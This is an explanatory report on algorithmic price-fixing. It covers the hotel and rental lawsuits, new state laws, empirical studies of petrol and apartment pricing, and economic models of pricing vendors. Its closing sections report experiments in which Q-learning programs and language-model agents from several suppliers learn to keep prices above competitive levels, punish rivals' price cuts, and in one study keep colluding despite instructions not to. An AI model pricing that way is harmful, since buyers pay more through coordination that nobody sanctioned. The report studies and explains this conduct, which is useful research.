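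The court treated this as conduct against each hotel's own interest, a recognised plus factor. It also noted that the hotels had struggled financially for years, that a few companies controlled a hard-to-enter market, and that the hotels knew their competitors used Cendyn and met them at industry events. Much of this would also be true of many industries where no one colludes. Room rates and empty rooms can also rise together because costs have gone up, or because hotels have decided to pursue fewer and richer gamblers. The guests did not have to rule out such explanations in their complaint, but they will have to do so with evidence at trial.

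The hotels also argued that they could override any recommendation. The court answered that "[p]rices are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the conspirators always stick to them, and that the alleged 90 percent acceptance rate supported an inference of agreement. The first point is sound, since cartel members often cheat. The acceptance rate is much weaker evidence, because hotels would also accept most recommendations from a program that was simply good at finding each hotel's most profitable price. In the two-firm example, a firm that follows advice to charge 3.33 is competing normally, but its decision to follow advice to charge 5 needs an explanation when it could earn more by dropping to 3.75. A court can infer little from the acceptance rate unless it also knows how the recommended prices compare with those each hotel would have chosen alone.

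The case has returned to the trial court, according to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. No court has found that the Atlantic City hotels fixed prices.

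Lawyers disagree about whether the two appeals conflict. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential split that might lead the Supreme Court to take up the question. Mayer Brown (2026) suggests that the outcomes may differ only because one complaint alleged pooled data and the other did not. Mayer Brown's reading fits the opinions better, especially since the Las Vegas guests had dropped the claim that succeeded in Atlantic City. The courts gave different weight to a hotel's freedom to refuse a price, but the Ninth Circuit was deciding whether a licence restrained the hotel that signed it, while the Third Circuit was deciding whether the hotels had agreed with one another. A hotel whose contract with Cendyn lets it refuse a price could still have promised its competitors that it would follow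 the program.

### Yardi: an allegation and a finding

The cases against Yardi, RealPage's competitor, show how much can depend on evidence that plaintiffs lack when they sue. Renters filed *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* in Seattle in September 2023, alleging that Yardi used landlords' confidential data to calculate their competitors' rents. In December 2024 the federal court let the case proceed. It inferred an agreement among the landlords (the rim) from allegations that they gave nonpublic data to a company they knew was advising their competitors, and raised rents even when that left apartments empty. It also decided that the per se rule applied, because an agreement among landlords to price through a common adviser would be price fixing. A year earlier in Nashville, Chief Judge Crenshaw had chosen the rule of reason for similar allegations against RealPage.

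A California state court reached a different result in *Mach v. Yardi Systems*. The case got past the complaint stage, and the court granted the defendants summary judgment. According to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, the court concluded that they had not violated state antitrust and unfair competition law because the software did not commingle nonpublic data.

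The two decisions do not conflict on the facts, because the Seattle court had to assume that the renters' account was true. But *Mach* is a reason for caution about the Atlantic City case, which also relies on an untested description of the software. *Mach* equally supports the Third Circuit's view that courts should allow discovery before deciding what a program does with its clients' data.

### Whether sharing data proves an agreement

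The plaintiffs in *Duffy* alleged that handing over confidential data made sense for landlords only if they were "assured" that competitors would not use it against them. Harrington rejects such arguments, accepting only the first of their three claims, that each firm gives its data to a third party.

The second claim is that the firm thereby shares its data with competitors. Harrington thinks this is almost certainly false if the software returns only a recommended price. Competitors' data may have influenced that price through training, but the process is too complex for a client to infer the data from the price.

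The third claim is that no firm would share its data unless its competitors did too. Harrington rejects this because a firm benefits from better pricing even if they don't. A vendor's program can track demand, costs and competitors' public rates, and adjust a hotel's prices faster than its staff could. Harrington therefore does not consider sharing data with a common vendor a plus factor.

The adoption dates in the Las Vegas case support this. Caesars adopted the software about four years before any other hotel company in the case, so it could hardly have been relying on those competitors to hand over their data too. The dates don't explain why later customers joined, or why Caesars kept using the software after they did, but they make shared use of the software, by itself, weak evidence of a rim.

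Harrington's second, less reassuring point is that a neighbour's bookings can affect a hotel's price even if the hotel never sees them, because the program can use them and return only a recommended price. Whether this harms guests depends on the program's objective. If it treats each hotel as a separate business, a half-empty neighbour is a reason to recommend a lower price, but if it maximises the hotels' joint profit, it can recommend that neither hotel cut its price.

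The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, goes further in its *Amicus Brief* supporting the Atlantic City guests. It argues that a conspiracy depends on whether competitors have centralised their decisions, even if they have not pooled any data. The economics support at least part of this argument, because a shared program can raise prices using only public information.

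In the two-firm example, suppose both firms use a program that starts at a price of 5, watches the competitor's public price, and immediately matches any cut. If one firm cuts to 4, the other does too. Each then sells 10 − 8 + 4 = 6 units and earns 24, less than the 25 it earned before. Neither firm gains by cutting, so both keep charging 5 without sharing any confidential data.

None of the rulings found that GuestRev worked this way, and matching prices is harder when hotels differ in quality and location. The example still shows that a rule against pooled data cannot prevent every kind of harm from shared software, though it does not show that the firms agreed to anything. If each firm bought the program for its own reasons, the result is tacit collusion, which section 1 does not cover. The institute's argument that centralised decisions amount to per se price fixing also requires that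 the firms centralised them together.

**A test based on adoption.** Harrington proposes economic evidence that could help with that step, based on the adoption rate, which is the share of competitors in a market that use the same intermediary. Harrington's model predicts that clients' prices will rise with the adoption rate if they have an agreement, and that their average prices will stay the same if they don't. In Las Vegas, the staggered start dates that counted against a rim would also help an economist run this test. Among the five hotel companies whose dates the Ninth Circuit gives, the adoption rate rose from one in five in late 2004 to two in five in 2008 and all five by 2014. An economist could check whether Caesars' prices rose, relative to demand, as the others joined. The recession that began in late 2007 and the presence of hotels outside the case would make the comparison harder.

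Plaintiffs could sometimes do this with public data before they sue. Harrington's other method is to audit the program to see whether, under the same demand conditions, it recommends higher prices when more competitors use it. That requires access to the program, which plaintiffs can normally get only through discovery.

Harrington's models also complicate the defence that a program is useful. When demand varies more, a client loses more by giving the program up, so the vendor can add a larger markup before clients leave. Demand at casino hotels can jump for a holiday weekend or a big convention, so a program could be both very useful to them and very effective at supporting high prices.

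### New laws in California and New York

Two states have responded with laws that make it less important whether the software pooled confidential data. Neither law applies to hotels in Nevada or New Jersey.

California's Assembly Bill 325 amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, effective January 1, 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The data can be public. If the allegations in *Gibson* are accurate, GuestRev would probably qualify, because it drew on competitors' public prices through RevCaster.

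Using such an algorithm is not illegal in itself. The law forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement that restrains trade, which the Cartwright Act already prohibited in general terms. It also forbids using or distributing one while coercing another person to adopt the price or term it recommends. This second ban does not require an agreement among the vendor's clients, so it could apply to a vendor that threatened to cut off clients who rejected its prices. It would not apply if clients followed the vendor's advice willingly and separately.

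The bill's change to pleading rules may matter more. A plaintiff suing under the Cartwright Act must now allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but need not allege facts tending to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. The rule covers all conspiracies under the Act, whether or not they involve an algorithm. A California state court therefore could not dismiss a case like *Gibson* merely because each hotel might have had its own reasons to buy the software. The change may help plaintiffs less in federal courts, which generally apply their own pleading rules even to state-law claims.

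New York's law, in force since December 15, 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes that information, and recommends rents or other lease terms. Training an algorithm on the information counts as processing it. A company may not knowingly or recklessly help landlords avoid competing, including by operating or licensing such software. The law also treats landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly follow the software's recommendations when setting rents.

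A tenant in New York therefore has to show what the software did and that the landlord knew, or recklessly ignored, what it was using, but does not need letters, meetings or plus factors to establish a rim. This removes the difficulty that defeated the Las Vegas guests' first claim, but it also catches landlords who bought a useful program for their own reasons. It also makes the facts in *Mach* decisive in a different way, since a program that collects no information from other landlords would fall outside the ban no matter how many landlords used it.

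RealPage sued New York's attorney general in federal court in November 2025, before the law took effect. It argued that rent recommendations are speech and that the state's restriction on them violated the First Amendment.

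## German petrol stations and American apartments: measured effects on prices

None of the lawsuits over rents and hotel rooms has established how much a shared pricing program raises prices. Economists have tried to measure the effect in one study of German petrol stations, where every price change is public, and another of American apartment buildings, where researchers could find out which program many landlords used. In both markets, sellers charged more when more of their local competitors had adopted pricing software. Neither study could show whether the competitors had agreed to charge more, though Harrington's adoption-rate test might.

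### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change to a federal office within a minute. Websites, apps and car navigation systems pass the prices on to drivers. The rule also lets a pricing program track every nearby competitor. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports to study what happened after software that learns from data became widely available to German stations in 2017.

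Stations do not disclose whether they use such software, so the economists inferred it from their prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article summarising the study, list the four signs they looked for:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its prices responded to changes in the price of crude oil
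- how strongly they responded to local weather

For each sign, the economists found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a lasting change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this standard, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-run station may be more likely to buy the software and more profitable even without it. The economists therefore looked at how many of the brand's other stations had adopted. If many had, the brand's headquarters had probably helped with the cost or the training, which would make any one station more likely to adopt regardless of its own circumstances. Using this approach, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by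 about 15 percent.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with a competitor in the local market. Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they should help a station whether or not it has competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40 percent, compared with markets where no station had adopted.

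An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives more detail about the 1,307 postcodes with exactly two stations. When only one station adopted, average margins and prices did not change. When both adopted, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38 percent, and the price rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. The 2021 draft used three signs of adoption instead of four and counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase in margins at 28 percent. The main pattern held despite these changes of method, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

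Margins began to rise about a year after both stations in a pair had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the programs needed to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. The evidence for the delay is fairly thin, because most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, which leaves only about six months of higher margins for a typical pair.

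The stations' behaviour supports the same interpretation. Once both had adopted algorithmic pricing, each became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut by cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. In the earlier two-firm example, programs that instantly matched any cut could hold the price at 5 using only public information. The German stations seem to have moved towards that outcome.

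The study does not show that these stations shared an intermediary, because Clark and Ershov could not observe which program any station used. Stations would share an intermediary only if they bought the same program. Otherwise, they would only be reacting to each other's prices. Harrington (2024) wrote in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* that German stations had widely adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems, and a German trade magazine had reported in 2017 that the software was available in Germany. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active there. They also knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand they mentioned.

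Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software that petrol stations use. They also suggest testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, to find any that keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

### Apartment rents in the United States

Unlike the petrol study, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had information on when property managers adopted pricing software and which program they chose, which they gathered from conference surveys, press releases and social media. Nearly all the adopters used either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, which belonged to Rainmaker until RealPage bought it in December 2017. The researchers combined this information with yearly rents and occupancy rates for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, a quarter of the buildings, containing 34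 percent of the apartments, used pricing software.

Rent-setting software could help each landlord respond faster to changes in demand, or it could set the rents that maximise its users' joint profit. In a boom, either effect would give users higher rents and more empty apartments than other landlords. In a recession, landlords who respond faster would cut rents to fill their buildings, while landlords who coordinate would keep rents higher and leave more apartments empty.

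During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the pricing software charged lower rents than landlords of similar buildings nearby and filled more apartments. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The software therefore made landlords respond faster to the market, which benefited some tenants during the recession. The higher rents during the recovery could have come from this faster response or from coordination among landlords.

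Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. Where more of the surrounding buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Strong local demand or faster pricing should raise both rents and occupancy. Higher rents with lower occupancy are more consistent with coordination, but they would also be consistent with higher costs in the neighbourhoods where many landlords used the program.

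They then tested the two explanations with a model of how renters in ten cities chose their homes. They estimated that a typical building would lose 3.26 percent of its tenants if it alone raised its rent by 1 percent, but only 1.30 percent if all the buildings in the data did the same. A program that prices for the whole group can therefore set higher rents than one that prices for a single building.

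Calder-Wang and Kim judged which explanation fitted better by estimating buildings' costs under each one. Each explanation implies a certain markup, and subtracting it from the actual rent gives an estimate of the building's costs. The markup should depend on how many similar buildings compete with it, but the costs should not. If the estimated costs vary with the competition, the implied markup is probably wrong.

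In the years before RealPage bought LRO, a model in which users of the same program maximised their joint profit fitted the data better than one in which they maximised their individual profits. The test statistics were 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. For 2018 and 2019, their test for full coordination among all of the merged company's clients was inconclusive, possibly because the company kept the two programs separate.

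LRO did not automatically pool competitors' lease records, but its users' rents also looked coordinated. If the test is right, sharing a pricing program can raise rents even without that kind of pooling. The RealPage settlement, which restricts pooled data more thoroughly than it restricts common pricing rules, may then leave part of the problem in place.

### How much renters paid

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination among users of the same program added $24.90 a month to the average user's rent in 2019, up from $13.60 in 2009. The average rent over the period was $1,374. They estimate that 4.2 million apartments nationally used the software, which would make the 2019 total about $105 million a month. They give an annual total of $1.5 billion, but twelve months at that rate is about $1.26 billion.

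If RealPage had coordinated the users of both programs as one group, the estimate would rise to $53.10 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim used the higher figure as their headline estimate in slides for an FTC conference in February 2026, with the disclaimer that their work was "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". The lower figure is the better estimate for 2019, because their evidence suggests that the two programs were not yet integrated.

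Each figure is the difference between the markups that the two explanations predict, so both depend on the model of demand. They also leave out any rent increases by landlords who did not use the software but could charge more because their competitors used it.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a larger estimate in December 2024. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by a housing advocacy group, reports $70 a month for each apartment in a building that used the software and more than $3.8 billion in total for 2023. The council's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) states that the estimate covers only the effect of coordination, not any benefit from more responsive pricing.

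The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that the council took its estimates of renters' sensitivity to price from a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, so its $70 estimate is not an independent measurement. The draft estimated that a 1 percent rent increase would lose a single building 4.79 percent of its tenants and the whole group 1.93 percent. The council varied its estimate of sensitivity between these figures according to the share of apartments using the software. The $70 estimate relies on both of these figures, which Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised.

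A PYMNTS article drawing on work by the researchers Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offers a reason why the Calder-Wang and Kim figure is fairly small. When most buildings are nearly full, a tenant who leaves over a rent increase has few places to go, so landlords are already poor substitutes for one another and gain less by coordinating. The article also argues that a landlord may leave an apartment empty for a while, because letting it now means giving up the chance of a higher rent if demand turns out to be strong.

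That second point challenges Calder-Wang and Kim's model, which doesn't include such waiting. They think the omission matters little because leases usually last a year or more, so one extra day of vacancy costs only a small part of a lease's value. But the point does mean that low occupancy alone is not a sign of collusion.

Landlords who learn more about demand from shared information may change their rents even if each is still maximising its own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate that effect from collusion.

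### What a vendor gains by changing prices

Harrington's models start from the difference between a firm that designs a program to set its own prices and a vendor that designs one to sell. The vendor knows that competing firms may use its program, which might seem a reason to build in a markup.

Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, found that a vendor acting alone would make prices respond more sharply to demand but would not raise the average price. If it did raise the average, a firm could do better by refusing the vendor's program and undercutting a competitor that used it.

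The two-firm example shows why. Suppose that the 10 in each firm's demand becomes 8 in half of all periods and 12 in the other half. A firm without a program cannot tell weak periods from strong ones, so it charges 3.33 throughout. If each firm had built its own program that could tell them apart, both would charge 2.67 when demand was weak and 4 when it was strong, which still averages 3.33.

Now suppose one vendor serves both firms and aims for the collusive average price of 5, setting prices of 4 when demand is weak and 6 when it is strong. Each firm would earn an average of 26 with the program but could earn 28.1 by dropping it while the other kept it, so neither would pay for it. The vendor can charge the highest fee if it keeps the average price at 3.33 but sets prices of 2.33 and 4.33. Each client then earns 23.2 before the fee, compared with 22.2 if it drops the program.

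Buyers pay more in the periods when they most want to buy. In this example, they lose about 0.8 per period compared with two programs built in-house, while the firms and the vendor together gain about 0.2. The loss is far smaller than the 19.4 that buyers lost under full collusion, but it requires no agreement between the firms. Harrington found that this harm grows when the firms' products are closer substitutes.

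Harrington cites his December 2025 working paper with Samuel Weinstein, *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms*, which proposes a remedy for harm that a vendor causes without any agreement.

A vendor that conspires with its clients would try to maximise their joint profit, but it would still have to keep them using the program. The two-firm example quantifies Harrington's point that the vendor can add a larger markup when demand varies more.

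If demand never varies, the program is useless and a client will leave if the average price goes above 3.33. If demand switches between 8 and 12, the vendor can raise the average to about 4.28 before leaving becomes more profitable. If it switches between 7 and 13, the limit is about 4.75. (These figures ignore the vendor's fee and any punishment beyond losing the program.)

A vendor that gives its clients no useful pricing help is also suspicious. Harrington points out that if firms still pay for its recommendations, the only thing they could plausibly be buying is coordination.

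Harrington expects an independent vendor to keep average prices competitive because firms would otherwise refuse the program. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a vendor that recommends coordinated prices could offer its existing clients more as the number of users grows, which may help to keep them. Whether clients would stay depends on how easily they could leave and undercut the rest. RealPage reported that more than 96 percent of its clients renewed in 2019 and 2020, which could mean that they were earning collusive profits, that they liked the forecasts, or that changing software was inconvenient.

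### A test based on the adoption rate

Harrington's adoption-rate test is based on these models. If users' average price rises with the adoption rate, that is evidence of an agreement. Harrington also compares users with non-users. Users should charge more on average than non-users if firms coordinated their decisions to adopt, and the same if they adopted independently.

Coordinated prices rise with the adoption rate because customers have fewer competitors outside the group to switch to. As more landlords use the program, tenants find fewer cheaper apartments elsewhere.

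The following rents are invented to show the two patterns. Each is an average over good and bad periods.

| Adoption rate | Independent adoption: users | Independent adoption: non-users | Coordinated adoption: users | Coordinated adoption: non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,020 | $2,005 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,060 | $2,030 |
| 80% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,120 | $2,070 |

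After Harrington started work on the test, a defendant in litigation over hotels' use of a data analytics company retained him, but the paper states that no client reviewed it.

Several things could produce the coordinated pattern without an agreement. If property taxes rose in the neighbourhoods where many landlords used the program, rents there would rise too. If adoption went from 20 to 80 percent during a boom, a program that only tracked demand well would raise rents over the same years, and an economist who compared the beginning with the end could mistake good forecasting for collusion. The test therefore needs averages over good and bad periods, or comparisons between places in the same year. Buildings that use the program also tend to be newer and more luxurious, so following the same buildings over time is safer than comparing them with their neighbours.

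A badly designed program could have the same effect. Calder-Wang and Kim mention experiments that a program runs at competing buildings at the same time. Suppose it raises the rent at one building by 5 percent to see how many tenants leave. If it does the same at the buildings they would have moved to, few will leave, and the program will underestimate how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent alone. The error grows as more landlords use the program, so rents rise with the adoption rate even though nobody intended it.

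Measurement errors can also hide coordination. If YieldStar and LRO each coordinated only their own clients, counting both programs' users as one group would give the wrong adoption rate. Even if average prices stay flat, a vendor acting alone can harm buyers by making prices vary more.

The German case is the hardest for Harrington's test. Margins there rose only when every station in a small market had adopted a pricing program, which is roughly what counts as a sign of agreement under the test. But the stations may have bought different programs for their own reasons, and those programs may have learned not to undercut each other. Harrington's model does not cover that possibility, because it assumes that a vendor designs the pricing rule rather than that the program learns it.

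## Learning agents that raise prices without being told to

Assad and colleagues suspected that the pricing programs at German petrol stations had learned not to undercut each other, but they could not look inside the programs. In a laboratory, economists can run pricing programs against each other for thousands of periods and record every decision. These experiments have repeatedly produced prices above the competitive level, even when the programs' only instruction was to earn profit. In most of them, each firm has its own program and sees only what its competitors charge, so the results show what can happen without a shared intermediary.

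### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every possible situation and a column for every price it can charge. Each entry estimates the total current and future profit from charging that price in that situation. In a pricing experiment, the situation is usually the prices that the firms charged last period.

After each period the program corrects one entry. Suppose it was in situation s, charged price a, earned a profit of π and ended up in situation s′. The new entry is

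Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the program gives its latest experience. The discount factor δ works as in the earlier two-firm example. The last term is the highest entry in the row for s′, the program's current estimate of what it can earn from then on.

In the two-firm example, suppose both firms have been charging 5. One program's entry for continuing to charge 5 is 500, and its entry for undercutting to 3.75 is 510, so it undercuts and earns 28.1. Its rival usually responds with a cut of its own, so the best entry in the next row is only 460. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the entry for undercutting becomes

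0.85 × 510 + 0.15 × (28.1 + 0.95 × 460) ≈ 503.3

If the same thing happens again, the entry falls to about 497.5, and the program goes back to charging 5. It has learned that undercutting does not pay, although nobody told it that its rival would retaliate.

The program sometimes charges a random price, because it might never find a better price if it always chose the highest entry. These random trials usually become rarer as the program gains experience.

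### The experiment that started the debate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices for two competing firms. Each firm sold a slightly different product that cost 1 to make, and customers could also buy neither. Competing firms would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 for each product. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program's memory held only the last period's two prices, which made 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The programs had no information about demand and could not communicate.

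The economists tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the speed at which random trials died out. They considered a program to have finished learning once its strategy had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Learning took between about 400,000 and several million periods, depending on how much the programs experimented.

To measure the outcome, they compared the firms' average profit with the competitive and monopoly profits:

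Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

This profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the combinations. In the earlier two-firm example, a gain of 0.85 would mean each firm earned about 24.6, compared with 22.2 under competition and 25 under full collusion. The gain fell from 0.85 to 0.64 with three programs and to 0.56 with four.

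High prices alone do not establish collusion, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs punished price cuts. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their learned strategies. The other program responded by cutting its price too, for example by about 13 percent, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both then climbed back to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the firm that cut first by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

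The programs never learned a grim trigger, and their punishment was milder than one. This makes sense because the programs experiment, and under a grim trigger one random price cut would have ended cooperation until further experiments happened to restore it.

The economists also tested programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival. These earned only slightly more than competitive profits. In programs that gave little weight to future profit, with a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell to 0.16. The high prices therefore seem to depend on memory of what the rival did and enough weight on future profit, the same conditions that sustain collusion in theory.

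### Four objections

The most practical objection is that the programs learned too slowly. At the midpoint of the settings, learning took 850,000 periods on average. That is more than 2,300 years for a firm that changes its price once a day, and about 19 months for one that changes it every minute. Few firms would tolerate random prices for that long. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices started to rise much earlier, but they set out to show what such programs eventually learn and leave open how long that takes.

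The market was also simple. Dorner argued in 2021 that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms and avoid the practical difficulties of machine learning. In a real market, a program may have difficulty distinguishing a competitor's price cut that is an attack from one that is a response to weaker demand. Dorner thought that it was probably too early to rewrite antitrust law for self-learning programs, but that centralised pricing hubs might already warrant legislation.

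Results may also depend on the program's design. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites research by Asker and colleagues, which found that prices can end up competitive or not depending on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have earned at prices it did not charge.

The most fundamental objection is that high prices may reflect a failure to learn. Suppose a program tried 3.75 only a few times, got poor results by chance, and never tried it again. It would keep charging 5 because its table was wrong, not because rivals would punish a lower price. A firm with a better program could profitably undercut it, so the high price would probably not last. If rivals did punish price cuts, undercutting would be unprofitable even for the better program. Abada and Lambin found that poor exploration can produce seemingly collusive prices. Den Boer and colleagues examined Calvano's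 programs in detail and concluded that the simulations "do not give sufficient evidence" that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies (quoted in Hartline, Long and Zhang, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024).

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, neither program could have done better against the other's final strategy, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2 percent. Together with the forced price cuts, this is good evidence that many of their programs had learned to punish, but we can infer little from it about whether a commercial program could learn to punish in time to be useful.

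### Language models get there faster

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are already trained on huge amounts of text, including writing about business and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into Calvano's market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its production cost, an upper limit on what customers would pay, and prices from up to 100 past periods, along with its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous period. The instructions, or prompt, made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer program.

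The researchers compared a profit prompt and a sales prompt, running each 21 times. The profit prompt added an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability. The sales prompt encouraged riskier experiments and included a note that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit prompt led to higher ones, with profits close to the monopoly level. Under the sales prompt, the average price was about 1.69, roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

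Missing information about sales does not explain this, because the profit-prompt agents answered yes in all 20 trials when asked whether a lower price would usually sell more. The prompt's wording also had effects its writer might not predict. Fish and colleagues added a statement to the sales prompt that early profit is better than late profit. This should weaken collusion, but prices barely changed, and the agents even wrote about price wars more often.

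To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers examined the agents' written plans. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because a written reason may not affect the price an agent sets, they then rewound the experiment to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Each trial also erased the agent's written insights, but that alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions. The plans affect prices, though by much less than the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

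The evidence of punishment is weaker than Calvano's. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price varied with its competitor's price in the previous period. With the profit prompt, a competitor's price cut of 0.10 was associated with the agent cutting its own price by only about 0.01 in the next period. The estimates imply that this response would eventually reach about 0.02 if the competitor kept its price down. That is a mild deterrent, and the researchers did not force a price cut to test whether it would have been profitable.

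The experiment had no hub. The two agents used the same model, but each had its own notes, and they could affect each other only through prices. Their queries were also not used to train the model, which ruled out one way a model's supplier could carry information between competitors.

The researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level.

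### The same model or different ones

If copies of one model coordinate because they make decisions in the same way, competitors could avoid the problem by buying from different suppliers. Lee tested this in September 2026 in markets of four firms, using the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. All had reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. The experiment covered every market with four copies of one model, every market with two copies each of two models, and the market with all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

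| Firms in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
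| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

Reading the GPT result as competition would be misleading, because those firms charged so much that many customers bought nothing, which hurt both the firms and their customers.

The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were in the market mattered more. Replacing two of four Claude firms with Gemini raised the gain from 0.79 to 0.92, while a market with one of each model was close to competitive. Most of the effects of individual mixtures are uncertain, because few would remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence is strongest for the market with one of each model.

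Lee traces much of the pattern to the opening prices. In every run, Gemini firms started at exactly 3.00 and Claude firms at exactly 2.50. Both models cut their prices over roughly the first 30 periods, then mostly stopped cutting. Gemini stopped at a higher price, so its presence tended to raise the price at which the market settled.

In these experiments, the identical opening prices show most clearly what a shared model can do by itself. Two sellers would both open at 3.00, without knowing of each other, because they had bought the same model. But the model's supplier did not pool their data or aim at their joint profit, so Lee's markets had no hub like the one landlords shared through RealPage.

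In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the Gemini firms kept the price up but earned less than the DeepSeek firms that followed them. Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average, and DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. An investigator who looked only for the most profitable firm would miss the ones that kept the price up.

Other experiments also find that some differences between firms limit how far agents raise prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and changed one feature at a time. Two agents told to maximise profit over a long horizon charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10 percent when one of them had a short horizon, and to 7 percent when one had less data on its competitor's past prices. It fell to between 2 and 8 percent when a language model faced a Q-learning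 program. The increase was still 21 percent when a larger version of the model was paired with a smaller one, with the larger version leading and the smaller one following.

*Institutional AI* (2026) studies pairs of firms that chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Lee reports that pairs of models from different suppliers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. In the same experiment, telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement system did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini agents did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion, so such instructions may work for some models and markets but are an unreliable safeguard.

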